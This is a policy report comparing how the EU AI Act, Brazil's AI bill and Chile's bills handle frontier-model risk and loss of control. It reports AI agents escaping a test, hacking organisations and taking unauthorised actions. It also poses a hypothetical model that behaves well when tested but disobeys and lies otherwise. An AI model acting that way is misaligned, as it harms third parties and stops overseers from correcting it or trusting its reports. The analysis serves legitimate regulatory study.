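# How Latin American policy and scholarship frame the risks of advanced AI

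## What is the difference between loss of control and present harms, and where does Latin America stand?

Latin American governments have responded to artificial intelligence (AI) with laws, bills, national strategies and regional declarations, and scholars have written extensively about these responses. Most of this writing concerns harm that AI systems already cause, such as when a police camera matches the wrong face or a scoring program turns down a loan and nobody can explain why. A much smaller part concerns the most capable AI systems and what might happen if the people responsible for them could no longer correct or stop them. People in the region disagree about how much attention each concern deserves, and some scholars there argue that talk of AI catastrophe diverts attention, money and legitimacy from people whom AI is hurting now.

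### Loss of control, catastrophe and present harms

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models, and in 2026 almost all of these come from the United States and China. Developers now often run models as agents, which work through multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser.

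Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer reliably correct or stop the systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on general-purpose AI that the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, defines it more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Such scenarios might arise if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to a summary of the report on the law blog Inside Privacy. Experts disagree widely about the odds, with some calling the scenario implausible and others thinking it likely enough to worry about, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

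Examples of the behaviour that worries them emerged in the summer of 2026. In July Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations on their own, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. In August the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, described a British safety evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. In all these cases AI systems went beyond the limits that people had set for them. Loss of control also requires that the people in charge be unable to correct or stop the system, which the disclosures alone do not establish.

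Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered. Loss of control is only one route to catastrophe. If a terrorist group used a model to learn how to make a biological weapon, the result could be catastrophic even though the model had done what its users asked. In a 2025 press release quoted by ASIS International, the European Commission likewise listed help with chemical or biological weapons separately from loss of control over a model.

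Present harms are those that AI systems already in use do to people. In Americas Quarterly's *AI in Latin America*, policy consultant Natalia Cote-Muñoz describes a facial recognition pilot that police in Rio de Janeiro began in 2019. The software produced many false matches, and in one well-known case officers detained the wrong woman for murder. The watchdog group O Panóptico found that 90% of the people arrested through the pilot were Black. A system can do harm regardless of its accuracy. In the Argentine province of Salta, the government began working with Microsoft in 2017 to predict which teenage girls would become pregnant, and state agents photographed the flagged girls and recorded their locations.

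The police in Rio could have switched their system off at any time. Officers made the wrong arrest because they relied on a bad match, and the remedies are familiar. A court can free the woman, and a legislature can ban the software. If an AI system could resist correction, those remedies might come too late or have no effect. The evidence also differs. O Panóptico could count arrests, whereas the case for worrying about loss of control rests on tests, near misses and arguments about systems that do not exist yet. The two concerns overlap, however, since the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked suffered a present harm.

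### A region that uses models from elsewhere

No company or government in Latin America develops a frontier model. The closest thing to an inventory of the AI the region does develop is Gomez Pineda (2025), *Trends in technological development, societal perception and legal initiatives on artificial intelligence*, written for the UN's International Telecommunication Union. It lists 15 notable AI projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, eight public and seven private. Gomez Pineda chose them by judgement because public sources lack the citation counts, training costs and user numbers that such lists usually rely on. They include credit scoring at the Brazilian bank Nubank, delivery routing at the Colombian company Rappi, and a system for judicial decisions at Colombia's Constitutional Court. Each entry is a tool for particular jobs or a centre that develops such tools. Some have foreign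 partners, such as Microsoft, which works with the Colombian government on a platform that monitors the Amazon.

International rankings give a rough idea of how far Latin America trails the leading countries in AI. Stanford University publishes an index of national AI activity that combines research, investment, infrastructure and other measures. Its list of the 25 leading countries, which Gomez Pineda reproduces with data for 2023, includes 16 from Europe and none from Latin America. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores countries from 0 to 1 on their preparedness for AI. Latin America and the Caribbean averaged 0.43 in 2023, against 0.72 for the G7 economies, 0.66 for the European Union and 0.34 for sub-Saharan Africa. Within the region, ranks varied widely, from 39th for Chile to 155th for Haiti, with Mexico 55th and Brazil 65th. The IMF's index is a weak indicator of which countries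 can build a frontier model, though, since Denmark and Estonia are both in its top five and neither has a frontier developer.

Latin America is short of money and infrastructure for AI. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, which compiles a regional index, found in 2024 that the creation of AI start-ups was at an early stage and concentrated in a few countries, in line with private investment. Cote-Muñoz puts the region's gap in digital connectivity at $68.5 billion and argues that relying on foreign infrastructure deepens its dependence on foreign technology.

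The courts of Buenos Aires are an example of that dependence. Local prosecutors and technologists developed PROMETEA, which drafts routine legal documents. It cut the time for each from 90 minutes to one, while lawyers kept the final decision. The courts have since begun to replace it with ChatGPT, which processes documents faster. In Americas Quarterly, Cote-Muñoz objects that the American product stores data abroad, makes more errors and handles Argentine law poorly. Such arguments concern digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control and supply the data, computing and AI systems it depends on.

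The Latin American public is more optimistic about AI than the region's scholars. In surveys that Gomez Pineda cites from Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, 70% of Mexican respondents expected AI products to bring more benefits than drawbacks, and respondents in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru also tended to expect this in every year from 2022 to 2024. But fewer than half of respondents in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia trusted AI companies to protect their personal data. Discrimination is a leading theme of the region's policy writing, but it was not a significant concern in any of the Latin American countries surveyed.

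Latin American legislatures have more power over how AI is used in their own countries than over how it is developed abroad. Brazil's or Chile's legislature can forbid its own police to use facial recognition, but it has much less power over a company training a model in California, unless that company wants to do business in Brazil or Chile.

### The two parts of the EU AI Act

Most AI bills in Latin America are modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The older part of the Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers by the danger of their use and sets duties for each tier.

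In Europe, the rules for an AI system depend on what it is used for. Some uses are illegal, such as scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only under narrow exceptions. High-risk uses are legal, but suppliers must meet requirements, such as those on risk management, before the product goes on sale. These uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, according to a European Parliament statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. AI safety components in products such as medical devices also count as high-risk. Suppliers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to disclose that AI is being used. All other systems are considered minimal risk and carry few duties.

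The scheme suits a system with one purpose. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a spam filter is not. The scheme fits a general-purpose model badly, because the same model can do both jobs in different products, and because some of the dangers come from what the model can do, whatever its buyer intended. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, and it became Chapter V of the Act.

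Chapter V classifies general-purpose models by capability. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, a model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). In early 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions and counted only a handful of companies with models in this class. The Commission can also add a model by its own decision, for instance after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

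The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk that comes from a model's high capabilities and can spread through the many products that depend on the model. Brazil's AI bill instead uses the term for a general-purpose system's adverse effects on fundamental rights.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer of a model in this class to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter stress in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow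 it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Developers that follow the Code must always examine four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure as a loop: the developer identifies risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, decides whether they are acceptable, and if they are not, adds safeguards and begins again.

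Even Chapter V may not cover a case like Anthropic's, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. An agent that breaks out of a test may be running on such a model. Yet Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which suggests that Chapter V could apply.

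The EU is already enforcing the Act's rules on the most capable models, but the high-risk rules, the main part of its use-based tiers, are still a year or more away. Bans on the worst uses have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Enforcement of the general-purpose duties began on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

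### Five markers for reading a law

Few Latin American texts use the phrase "loss of control", so searching only for that phrase would miss relevant provisions. The five markers below for identifying such provisions are this report's own, and no legislature or court uses them. The last column applies them to the EU Act.

| Marker | What counts | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Names the risk | The text refers to AI systems escaping human control, in any wording | Partly |
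| Trigger | Duties begin at a level of capability or computing power | Yes |
| Tests | Developers must test for dangerous capabilities | Yes |
| Incident reports | Developers must report serious incidents to an authority | Yes |
| Evaluating body | The text creates a public body able to evaluate frontier models | Yes, though its resources are uncertain |

The Act only partly names the risk, because its articles on general-purpose models never mention loss of control. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's site, comes closest, referring to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves. Recitals help judges interpret a European law but create no duties. The Code of Practice names loss of control explicitly, but it is voluntary and is not part of the Act.

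Testing is a firmer marker, although developers test their own models. According to the policy institute IISD, the International AI Safety Report also recommends capability evaluations and incident reporting, so these two markers follow expert advice as well as European law.

Choosing who evaluates advanced models is the hardest decision. Many countries that want an evaluating body set up an AI safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test these models and advise government on their risks. The EU gave the task to the AI Office, and the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 reform extended the Office's remit to AI systems that a company builds on models from its own corporate group, and the Office may order access to those systems and inspect premises. The EU also wrote into the reform that the Commission should give the Office enough permanent staff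 with deep expertise, which suggests that some people doubted its ability to use its legal powers.

The five markers detect specific preparation for loss of control, so a law with a low score, or even zero, may still cover it. For example, a law might require every supplier to keep its AI systems safe for as long as people use them, and let an authority withdraw any unsafe system. That law would show none of the markers, but a judge could apply it to an agent that had escaped its operator's control. General duties of this kind are common in consumer and product law.

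They can mislead in the other direction too, since a legislature can copy a computing threshold without hiring anyone who could check it. They also fit sudden failures better than slow ones. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, and no incident report would record the moment it happened. In Latin America, a threshold of 10^25 operations would at present apply to no domestic developer, only to foreign companies that offer their models there. A drafter who leaves it out may therefore have judged it useless without having any view on whether the risk is real.

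## What would Brazil's AI bill do about the most capable models?

Brazil's main AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, sorts AI systems into risk tiers, like the EU AI Act, and adds a few duties for general-purpose models. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and as of 1 October 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. If it became law in the Senate's form, a company offering a frontier model in Brazil would have to assess the model's risks, keep records of its tests and report serious incidents. None of these duties would depend on how capable the model is, though the heavier ones would depend on whether it could harm fundamental rights, and the developer would judge this first.

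### From a commission of jurists to a postponed vote

The bill grew out of the work of a commission of jurists that the Senate appointed in 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced it in 2023. That August, at his request, the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine the bills related to the jurists' final report, according to the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. A rapporteur in Brazil's Congress weighs amendments and often writes a substitute text, which replaces the original bill if members approve it.

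Gomes issued new versions of his substitute on 4 July, 28 November, 3 December and 5 December 2024, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The committee approved the last of these, and the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December with a wording change to one article. The record lists four senators who opposed it (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta), although Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, calls the vote unanimous.

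In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee with Luísa Canziani as president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The committee also held a seminar in Fortaleza that November, which the Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes summarised in *Informação Técnica*.

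The vote then slipped twice. In early June 2026 Ribeiro was in Lisbon arguing for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). Days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. He had a practical reason, since a bill that the Chamber amends must go back to the Senate. Ribeiro was also still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). The vote was delayed again in July, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

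Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that on 1 October the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached. It is unclear whether the Chamber has acted on the bill since then, or whether Ribeiro has published a substitute. Until he does, the Senate's work is the best guide to what a Brazilian AI law would contain.

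The articles below come from the substitute Gomes presented in *Complementação de Voto* on 28 November 2024. He revised it twice more before the Senate voted, so some numbers and wording may differ in the text that passed.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Article 13 bans the development, deployment and use of AI for purposes the bill classes as "excessive risk". These include manipulating people into harmful behaviour, exploiting their vulnerabilities, and predicting crimes from someone's personality or past conduct. Governments may not give citizens a universal score that unfairly decides their access to services. The article also bans systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the developer intended.

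The bill would also ban live facial recognition in public places, with four exceptions. Police could use it in a criminal investigation if a judge agrees and no other evidence is available, to search for victims and missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or serve arrest warrants. The last exception is broad and would probably let police in Rio de Janeiro continue to scan crowds for wanted people, though they would first have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

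The ban on autonomous weapons is the one on the list most directly related to human control. The bill defines these weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Tersandro Vilela, writing in BSB Capital after the vote, describes the same ban in the approved text. But Article 1 exempts AI systems developed and used solely for national defence. On a plain reading, the ban would therefore not apply to the armed forces, the most likely users of such weapons, though it would still apply to police forces and private security companies.

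Developers must also take measures to keep others from using their systems for a banned purpose. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot, for example, would have to make it refuse requests for child abuse images. However, the list does not mention biological weapons or hacking, both of which the EU's Code of Practice covers.

Article 14 lists 13 high-risk uses, including hiring, university admissions, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation, border control and self-driving vehicles. These uses are legal, but companies must test the systems, document them, reduce discriminatory bias and assess their effects on fundamental rights. People affected by a system may demand an explanation and a human review. Regulators can add uses to the list, and one criterion is that a system is so opaque that people have serious difficulty controlling or supervising it.

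Two of the bill's provisions on high-risk systems are weaker than they look. The first entry on its list of such systems covers AI safety devices in critical infrastructure such as power and water networks, but only if they do not determine the outcome or the functioning of the service. Read literally, the entry could cover a system that advises the operators of a power grid but not one that runs the grid, which may be a drafting error. Article 8 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand it and intervene. However, a company can replace this oversight with "effective alternative measures" if it proves that oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which is most likely for the systems that people find hardest to supervise.

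Gomes rejected a senator's amendment that would have taken AI used in the courts off the high-risk list wherever a person supervised it. He argued that supervision does not necessarily reduce risk, because operators may trust a system's results too much to question them. He was concerned that people would fail to correct a system, which is a different problem from a system that evades correction.

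### General-purpose models and the Brazilian meaning of systemic risk

Articles 29 to 33 cover general-purpose and generative systems. Before releasing one, the developer must carry out a preliminary assessment to identify its expected level of risk, including any systemic risk. Gomes refused to delete this assessment from the bill because it was important for classifying risks, but in the same revision he changed it from an obligation to a voluntary "good practice" for other AI systems.

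Article 4 defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Gomes added the term in his November revision so that the additional duties would apply only to general-purpose systems that carry this kind of risk. The EU instead bases its definition on a model's capabilities, with a computing threshold as the trigger.

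The two definitions would often cover different models. Suppose millions of Brazilians use a small chatbot to find out which benefits they can claim, and it regularly misinforms Black applicants. That could be a systemic risk under Brazil's bill, though the model would fall far below the EU's threshold. Or suppose a company trains a far larger model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, but nobody has yet misused it. The EU would presume systemic risk from the size of the training run, while under Brazil's bill the classification would depend on what harm the developer foresaw.

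Unlike the EU's threshold, the Brazilian definition does not need updating as algorithms and hardware improve. It is also broad enough to include a catastrophe, since life is a fundamental right. However, it lacks a test that a regulator can apply from outside before anything goes wrong. A company can count the operations in a training run, but it has to judge whether a model might significantly affect fundamental rights, and a company that wants to avoid the extra duties has an incentive to judge leniently.

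If the developer does find systemic risk, Article 30 applies before the model goes on sale. The developer must:

- describe the model and write technical documentation for the companies that build on it;
- document the tests and analyses it has done to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks;
- document the risks that remain because it cannot mitigate them;
- use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data;
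- design the model to use less energy and fewer resources.

These duties also apply to open-source models. They resemble parts of the EU's rules but do not include adversarial testing or protection of the model against theft. They also do not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model, so a company could record that its model sometimes deceives people and that it has no remedy, then release the model.

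Article 31 goes further in one respect, requiring the developer of a generative system to reduce foreseeable risks as well as document them, whether or not those risks are systemic. It lists risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, free expression and access to information. Regulators can demand proof that the developer has complied, but only within a specific administrative proceeding. They can also simplify or waive any of the duties for general-purpose and generative systems.

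### Incident reports and the regulator

Under Article 42, companies must report serious security incidents, including risks to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights or the democratic process. Regulators can then order the company to reverse or limit the damage. The reporting duty takes effect only after regulators set a deadline for reports and criteria for what counts as serious.

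The bill spreads enforcement across a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA in Portuguese), which the data protection authority (ANPD) coordinates. Existing industry regulators keep control of AI in their own fields, and the ANPD has full powers over activities that have no regulator. A general-purpose model belongs to no single industry, so the ANPD would probably supervise its developer.

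The bill would give the ANPD considerable formal powers to audit high-risk systems, fine companies and suspend the development, supply or operation of a system. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation or, for companies, 2% of their group's gross revenue in Brazil. If the ANPD had good reason to fear irreparable harm, it could take preventive measures before a case ended. The regulatory structure would also include two advisory bodies, a council for cooperation among regulators and a committee of experts and scientists.

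The Senate may not have had the power to create this system, because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose new federal executive bodies. That is probably why the government sent Congress a companion bill, Bill 6237/2025, in late 2025. According to the lawyers' institute IAB Nacional (2025), the companion bill would regulate how the SIA works and change some provisions of the main bill. It would also create a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence and specify who sits on the committee of experts and on a second committee for regulation and innovation. If the Chamber passed the main bill without its companion, a company facing a fine might challenge the SIA's legal basis in court.

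### A model that deceives its evaluators

Suppose an American company sells access to a general-purpose model in Brazil, both as a chatbot and as a service on which other companies build products. Its evaluators find that the model behaves well when it detects a test, but otherwise sometimes takes actions it was told not to take and then lies about them. As far as anyone knows, the model has not harmed any Brazilians.

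If the company discovers this before release, the bill has little effect. Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. The company would not have to tell anyone in Brazil, and if it dropped the model, Brazilian regulators might never hear of it. The exception could be hard to apply when a test reaches the real world by accident, as in the incident Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. If one of the organisations that its models hacked had been Brazilian, a court would have had to decide whether the test counted as a test in real conditions.

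If the company decides to release the model anyway, it must first complete the preliminary assessment. The criteria for high risk include poor auditability that hinders control or supervision, which is a fairly good description of a model that deceives its auditors. To find systemic risk, however, the company would have to connect the deception to a potential harm to fundamental rights. That would be easy if it expected hospitals or welfare offices to use the model, but if it expected the model mainly to write software, it could argue that there was no such connection. If the company did find systemic risk, it would have to document the tests and any remaining danger, but it would not have to publish the result or delay the release.

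If the evaluators instead discover the deception after the model is on sale, Article 25 contains the strongest duty in the example. Companies that learn of an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights must immediately inform the ANPD, the industry regulators and the other companies in the supply chain. But this duty appears in the section on impact assessments for high-risk systems, and the company's lawyers would argue that it applies only to those systems. Article 42 is less likely to apply, since a bad test result is not obviously a serious security incident. The ban on manipulative systems would not help, because it covers only systems built for the purpose of manipulation.

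The bill's effect therefore depends largely on what Brazilian customers do with the model. If a hospital had built a diagnostic tool on it, that tool would be high-risk. The hospital and its supplier would have to keep their impact assessment up to date, and the American company would have to cooperate with them to reduce the risk. The health regulator could then act alongside the ANPD. The model would be no more honest if a Brazilian start-up used it to write code, but none of these duties or powers would apply.

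The ANPD could still intervene. Under Article 12, it could reclassify a system after hearing the company, and it could order an impact assessment. Once the system counted as high-risk, the ANPD could audit it and, if it feared irreparable harm, take preventive measures. To check the evaluators' findings, it would need technical staff or an outside body. Article 34 would allow it to accredit Brazilian or foreign organisations to check compliance, so it might turn to a foreign laboratory. A customer or a consumer group could also sue, but would have to show that the system affected someone's rights.

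### The bill on the five markers

The bill clearly meets only one of the five markers from the previous section, the duty to report serious incidents.

| Marker | Brazil's bill (text of 28 November 2024) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Names the risk | No. The nearest wording concerns opaque systems that people struggle to control | Partly |
| Trigger | No. Extra duties depend on effects on fundamental rights | Yes |
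| Tests | Partly. Developers must document their tests, but the bill does not mention dangerous capabilities | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes, once regulators have set the criteria | Yes |
| Evaluating body | No. The ANPD can audit high-risk systems, but no body has the task of evaluating frontier models | Yes |

The first row could be scored more generously, because a model that its developers can no longer supervise would meet the criterion on opacity. But a loan-scoring program that nobody can explain would also meet it, and the rest of the article suggests that Gomes had that kind of program in mind.

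The score also understates what a determined regulator could do. Article 17 requires every company in the supply chain to guarantee the safety of its AI systems, whatever their risk tier, under rules that regulators would write later. Together with the power to suspend a system, this general duty could cover loss of control without naming it. The ANPD could use it to demand tests for deception or hacking ability without waiting for Congress to amend the law, though the bill would not oblige the agency to do so.

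Gomes presented this restraint as a strength. He described his November text as more favourable to innovation and less reliant on checks before release, and contrasted it with a European "precautionary" approach that critics had called disproportionate and static. Correcting problems after release may work well enough for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it is poorly suited to loss of control, where the fear is that correction will come too late.

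### What critics asked senators and deputies to change

Civil society groups mostly wanted stronger protections for workers and against discrimination. The digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede commented on the original bill in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023). It argued that developers must take active responsibility for transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards, and warned that AI would otherwise entrench structural discrimination and "racist and colonial perspectives".

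In the last weeks of 2024, Data Privacy Brasil tried to stop the bill from being weakened. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) had asked for changes, and in the 28 November text Gomes removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. He also eased the duties for high-risk systems. Data Privacy Brasil publicly objected, but in *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil* it welcomed the version that the committee approved on 5 December as still protective of fundamental rights.

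In its technical note, CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society representatives that steers Brazil's internet policy, welcomed the bill's support for public purchases of Brazilian AI systems and for test environments where companies can try out new products. It also pointed to the bill's simpler rules for research that increases Brazil's technological independence.

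Industry wanted lighter and more predictable rules. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, called for clear regulation that would promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios warned that the bill, if left unchanged, could reduce the predictability it promised to provide. In September 2024, the Senate had held a hearing on self-regulation, where a lawyer for the CNI spoke alongside representatives of two Washington policy organisations, one of them a technology industry association. The later text of the bill lets companies form associations to regulate themselves and draw up codes of conduct.

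The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio, 2024) perhaps came closest to requesting frontier provisions, in a note on an earlier draft. It proposed reorganising the whole bill into three parts, on competition, risk control and innovation. The risk-control part would seek quick and efficient ways to monitor, prevent and reduce the risks of present and future technologies. That could include frontier models, but the proposal did not name them or suggest a threshold. ITS Rio's complaint in the same passage was that the draft ignored competition and jobs.

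None of the 20 senators' amendments summarised in Gomes's November report (numbers 130 to 149) proposes a capability threshold or tests for dangerous capabilities. Five concern workers, and most of the others cover topics such as the lists of banned and high-risk uses, penalties, health care and government use of AI. Amendment 149, from Senator Nelsinho Trad, came closest by proposing safety measures for AI systems that converse with users. Gomes at first rejected it, calling the subject important but complex enough to deserve separate hearings and perhaps its own law. By 3 December he had accepted part of it, according to the Senate's record.

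### The national AI plan and a proposed safety institute

Brazil's government is also spending on AI, mostly to build domestic capacity. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) had a budget of about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028 at its launch in July 2024. Roughly R$13.8 billion of this was for business innovation and R$5.8 billion for infrastructure and AI development. About R$103 million, less than 0.5%, was for supporting regulation and governance. The plan is mainly about digital sovereignty, and its governance budget would have to cover far more than advanced models.

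The AI bill shares some of these ambitions. Article 59 encourages public investment in Brazilian research and in sustainable data centres. In June 2026 Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on data-centre investment, but ruled out adding its larger incentives to the AI bill, as Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*.

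Neither the plan's infrastructure spending nor the bill's audit powers would give Brazil a public body that can test advanced models. ITS Rio and CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations, have proposed a national AI safety institute, which could fill this gap. In the case of the deceptive model, the institute could repeat the company's tests, or run its own, and tell the ANPD whether the danger was real. It would need access to the model, which a foreign developer might refuse unless the law required it.

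The Senate's bill does not provide for an institute of this kind. IAB Nacional's summary of the government's companion bill mentions only the council and the two committees. The committee of experts and scientists is the closest substitute, since Article 54 charges it with guiding and supervising AI development and use on technical and scientific grounds. Its powers would depend on later regulation, and advising on AI in general is different from testing particular models in a laboratory.

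## What do Chile and Mexico count as an AI risk?

Legislators in Chile and Mexico worry about much the same dangers as those in Brazil, such as AI that manipulates people, scores them, discriminates against them or watches them in the street. None of the main texts in either country appears to mention loss of control. Chile's first bill would still have given the state more power over a dangerous model than Brazil's bill would, because it would have required a permit to use any AI system. Chile's current government wants a law without permits. Mexico has many bills but no general AI law, partly because its Congress may lack the power to pass one.

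### Chile's 2023 motion: a permit for every system

Members of Congress, not the government, introduced Chile's bill. In *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, the deputy Lagomarsino Guzmán (2023) modelled the bill on the European Union's 2021 draft and cited recent news to explain why Chile needed a law. A Kuwaiti outlet had shown an AI-generated newsreader, a Colombian judge had relied on ChatGPT's answers in a constitutional case, and Chile's prosecutors had announced a system to find patterns in criminal records. Lagomarsino wanted to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to protect consumers, personal data and intellectual property. He also wanted an area of "digital sovereignty" in which the Chilean state would settle the ethical and legal questions itself.

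His bill (Boletín 15869-19) would have created a National Artificial Intelligence Commission, chaired by the science minister. The two chambers' science committees and the council of university rectors would each have recommended two more members, and none of them would have been paid. Anyone who wanted to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile would first have had to send the commission its technical documentation. The commission could have run its own tests, feeding the system data and putting it in particular situations, and would have had 60 days to approve the application, reject it or ask for changes. A permit would have lasted five years, but substantially modifying the system would have required a new one.

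The motion would have banned four kinds of system:

- those that use subliminal techniques to change people's behaviour in harmful ways;
- those that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group because of its members' age or disability;
- those with which public authorities score people's trustworthiness and then treat them unfairly;
- those that identify people remotely by their biometric data in public places.

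The last ban had wide exceptions. With a court order, Chile's two police forces could have used such a system to find anyone suspected of any offence in the Penal Code.

Its list of high-risk systems covered 11 uses. Most involved decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a welfare benefit, but the list also included water, electricity and gas supply and the dispatch of ambulances. Another clause added any system whose risks to health, safety or fundamental rights were at least as serious and as likely as those of the listed uses. Unlike Brazil's entry on critical infrastructure, the utilities entry did not exclude the systems that run the service.

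The motion required high-risk systems to have a risk management plan, automatic logs, protection against tampering, and a button for starting, interrupting and switching off the system. The button is the closest the motion came to addressing loss of control. It suits a machine in a Chilean factory better than a model on a server in the United States, and it would do little about an agent that had copied itself to another computer.

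The rules on incidents went further than those in Brazil's bill. They defined "serious incident" to include near misses, meaning events that could have caused a death, serious damage or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure but did not. Developers, suppliers and users would have had to report such incidents, as well as any malfunction. The commission would then have had to suspend the system for everyone for up to 15 days while it decided whether to withdraw the permit.

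The commission could hardly have used these powers, although they look strong on paper. The motion defined AI broadly enough to include statistical methods, and defined a "user" as any person or organisation using such a system. Read literally, it would have required a permit for a student using ChatGPT or a shopkeeper forecasting sales with a statistics program. Chatbots make mistakes every day, so if each mistake counted as a malfunction, the commission, whose members were volunteers, would have had to keep suspending the country's most popular AI products.

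The penalties were uneven too. Developing or using a banned system carried a prison term of five to ten years, while most other violations carried a fine of 200 UTM (a unit Chilean law uses for fines), or about US$14,000 at December 2026 values. A company that failed to report a serious incident would have paid double and lost its permit, though only losing the permit would have mattered to a frontier developer.

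### The 2024 bill: companies classify their own systems

President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress its own bill on 7 May 2024 (Boletín 16821-19). The bill kept the European categories but dropped the permits. A company would classify its own system and follow the rules for that category, and an authority would check afterwards.

*Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), the message in which Boric explained the bill to deputies, sets out four tiers of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. Article 6 bans seven kinds of system in the first tier. Two of the bans concern manipulation, and the others cover biometric categorisation, social scoring, live biometric identification in public places, scraping faces from the internet or security cameras, and reading people's emotions at work, at school, at borders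 or in criminal justice.

As in the 2023 motion, the ban on live identification would have an exception for the police. They could use the technology to prevent, investigate or punish crimes, to enforce sentences and to protect against threats to public security. The ban would therefore hardly restrict the police, though it would apply in full to a shopping centre, for example. The motion required a court order for police use, but the message does not mention one.

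Article 7 of the bill defines high-risk uses as those with a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. An advisory council with members from government, universities, the technology industry and civil society would propose a list of these uses, and the science ministry would set it by regulation. The ministry could then update the list without returning to Congress, for example by adding some uses of AI agents if agents began to cause serious harm. However, readers of the bill can't tell which companies it would burden.

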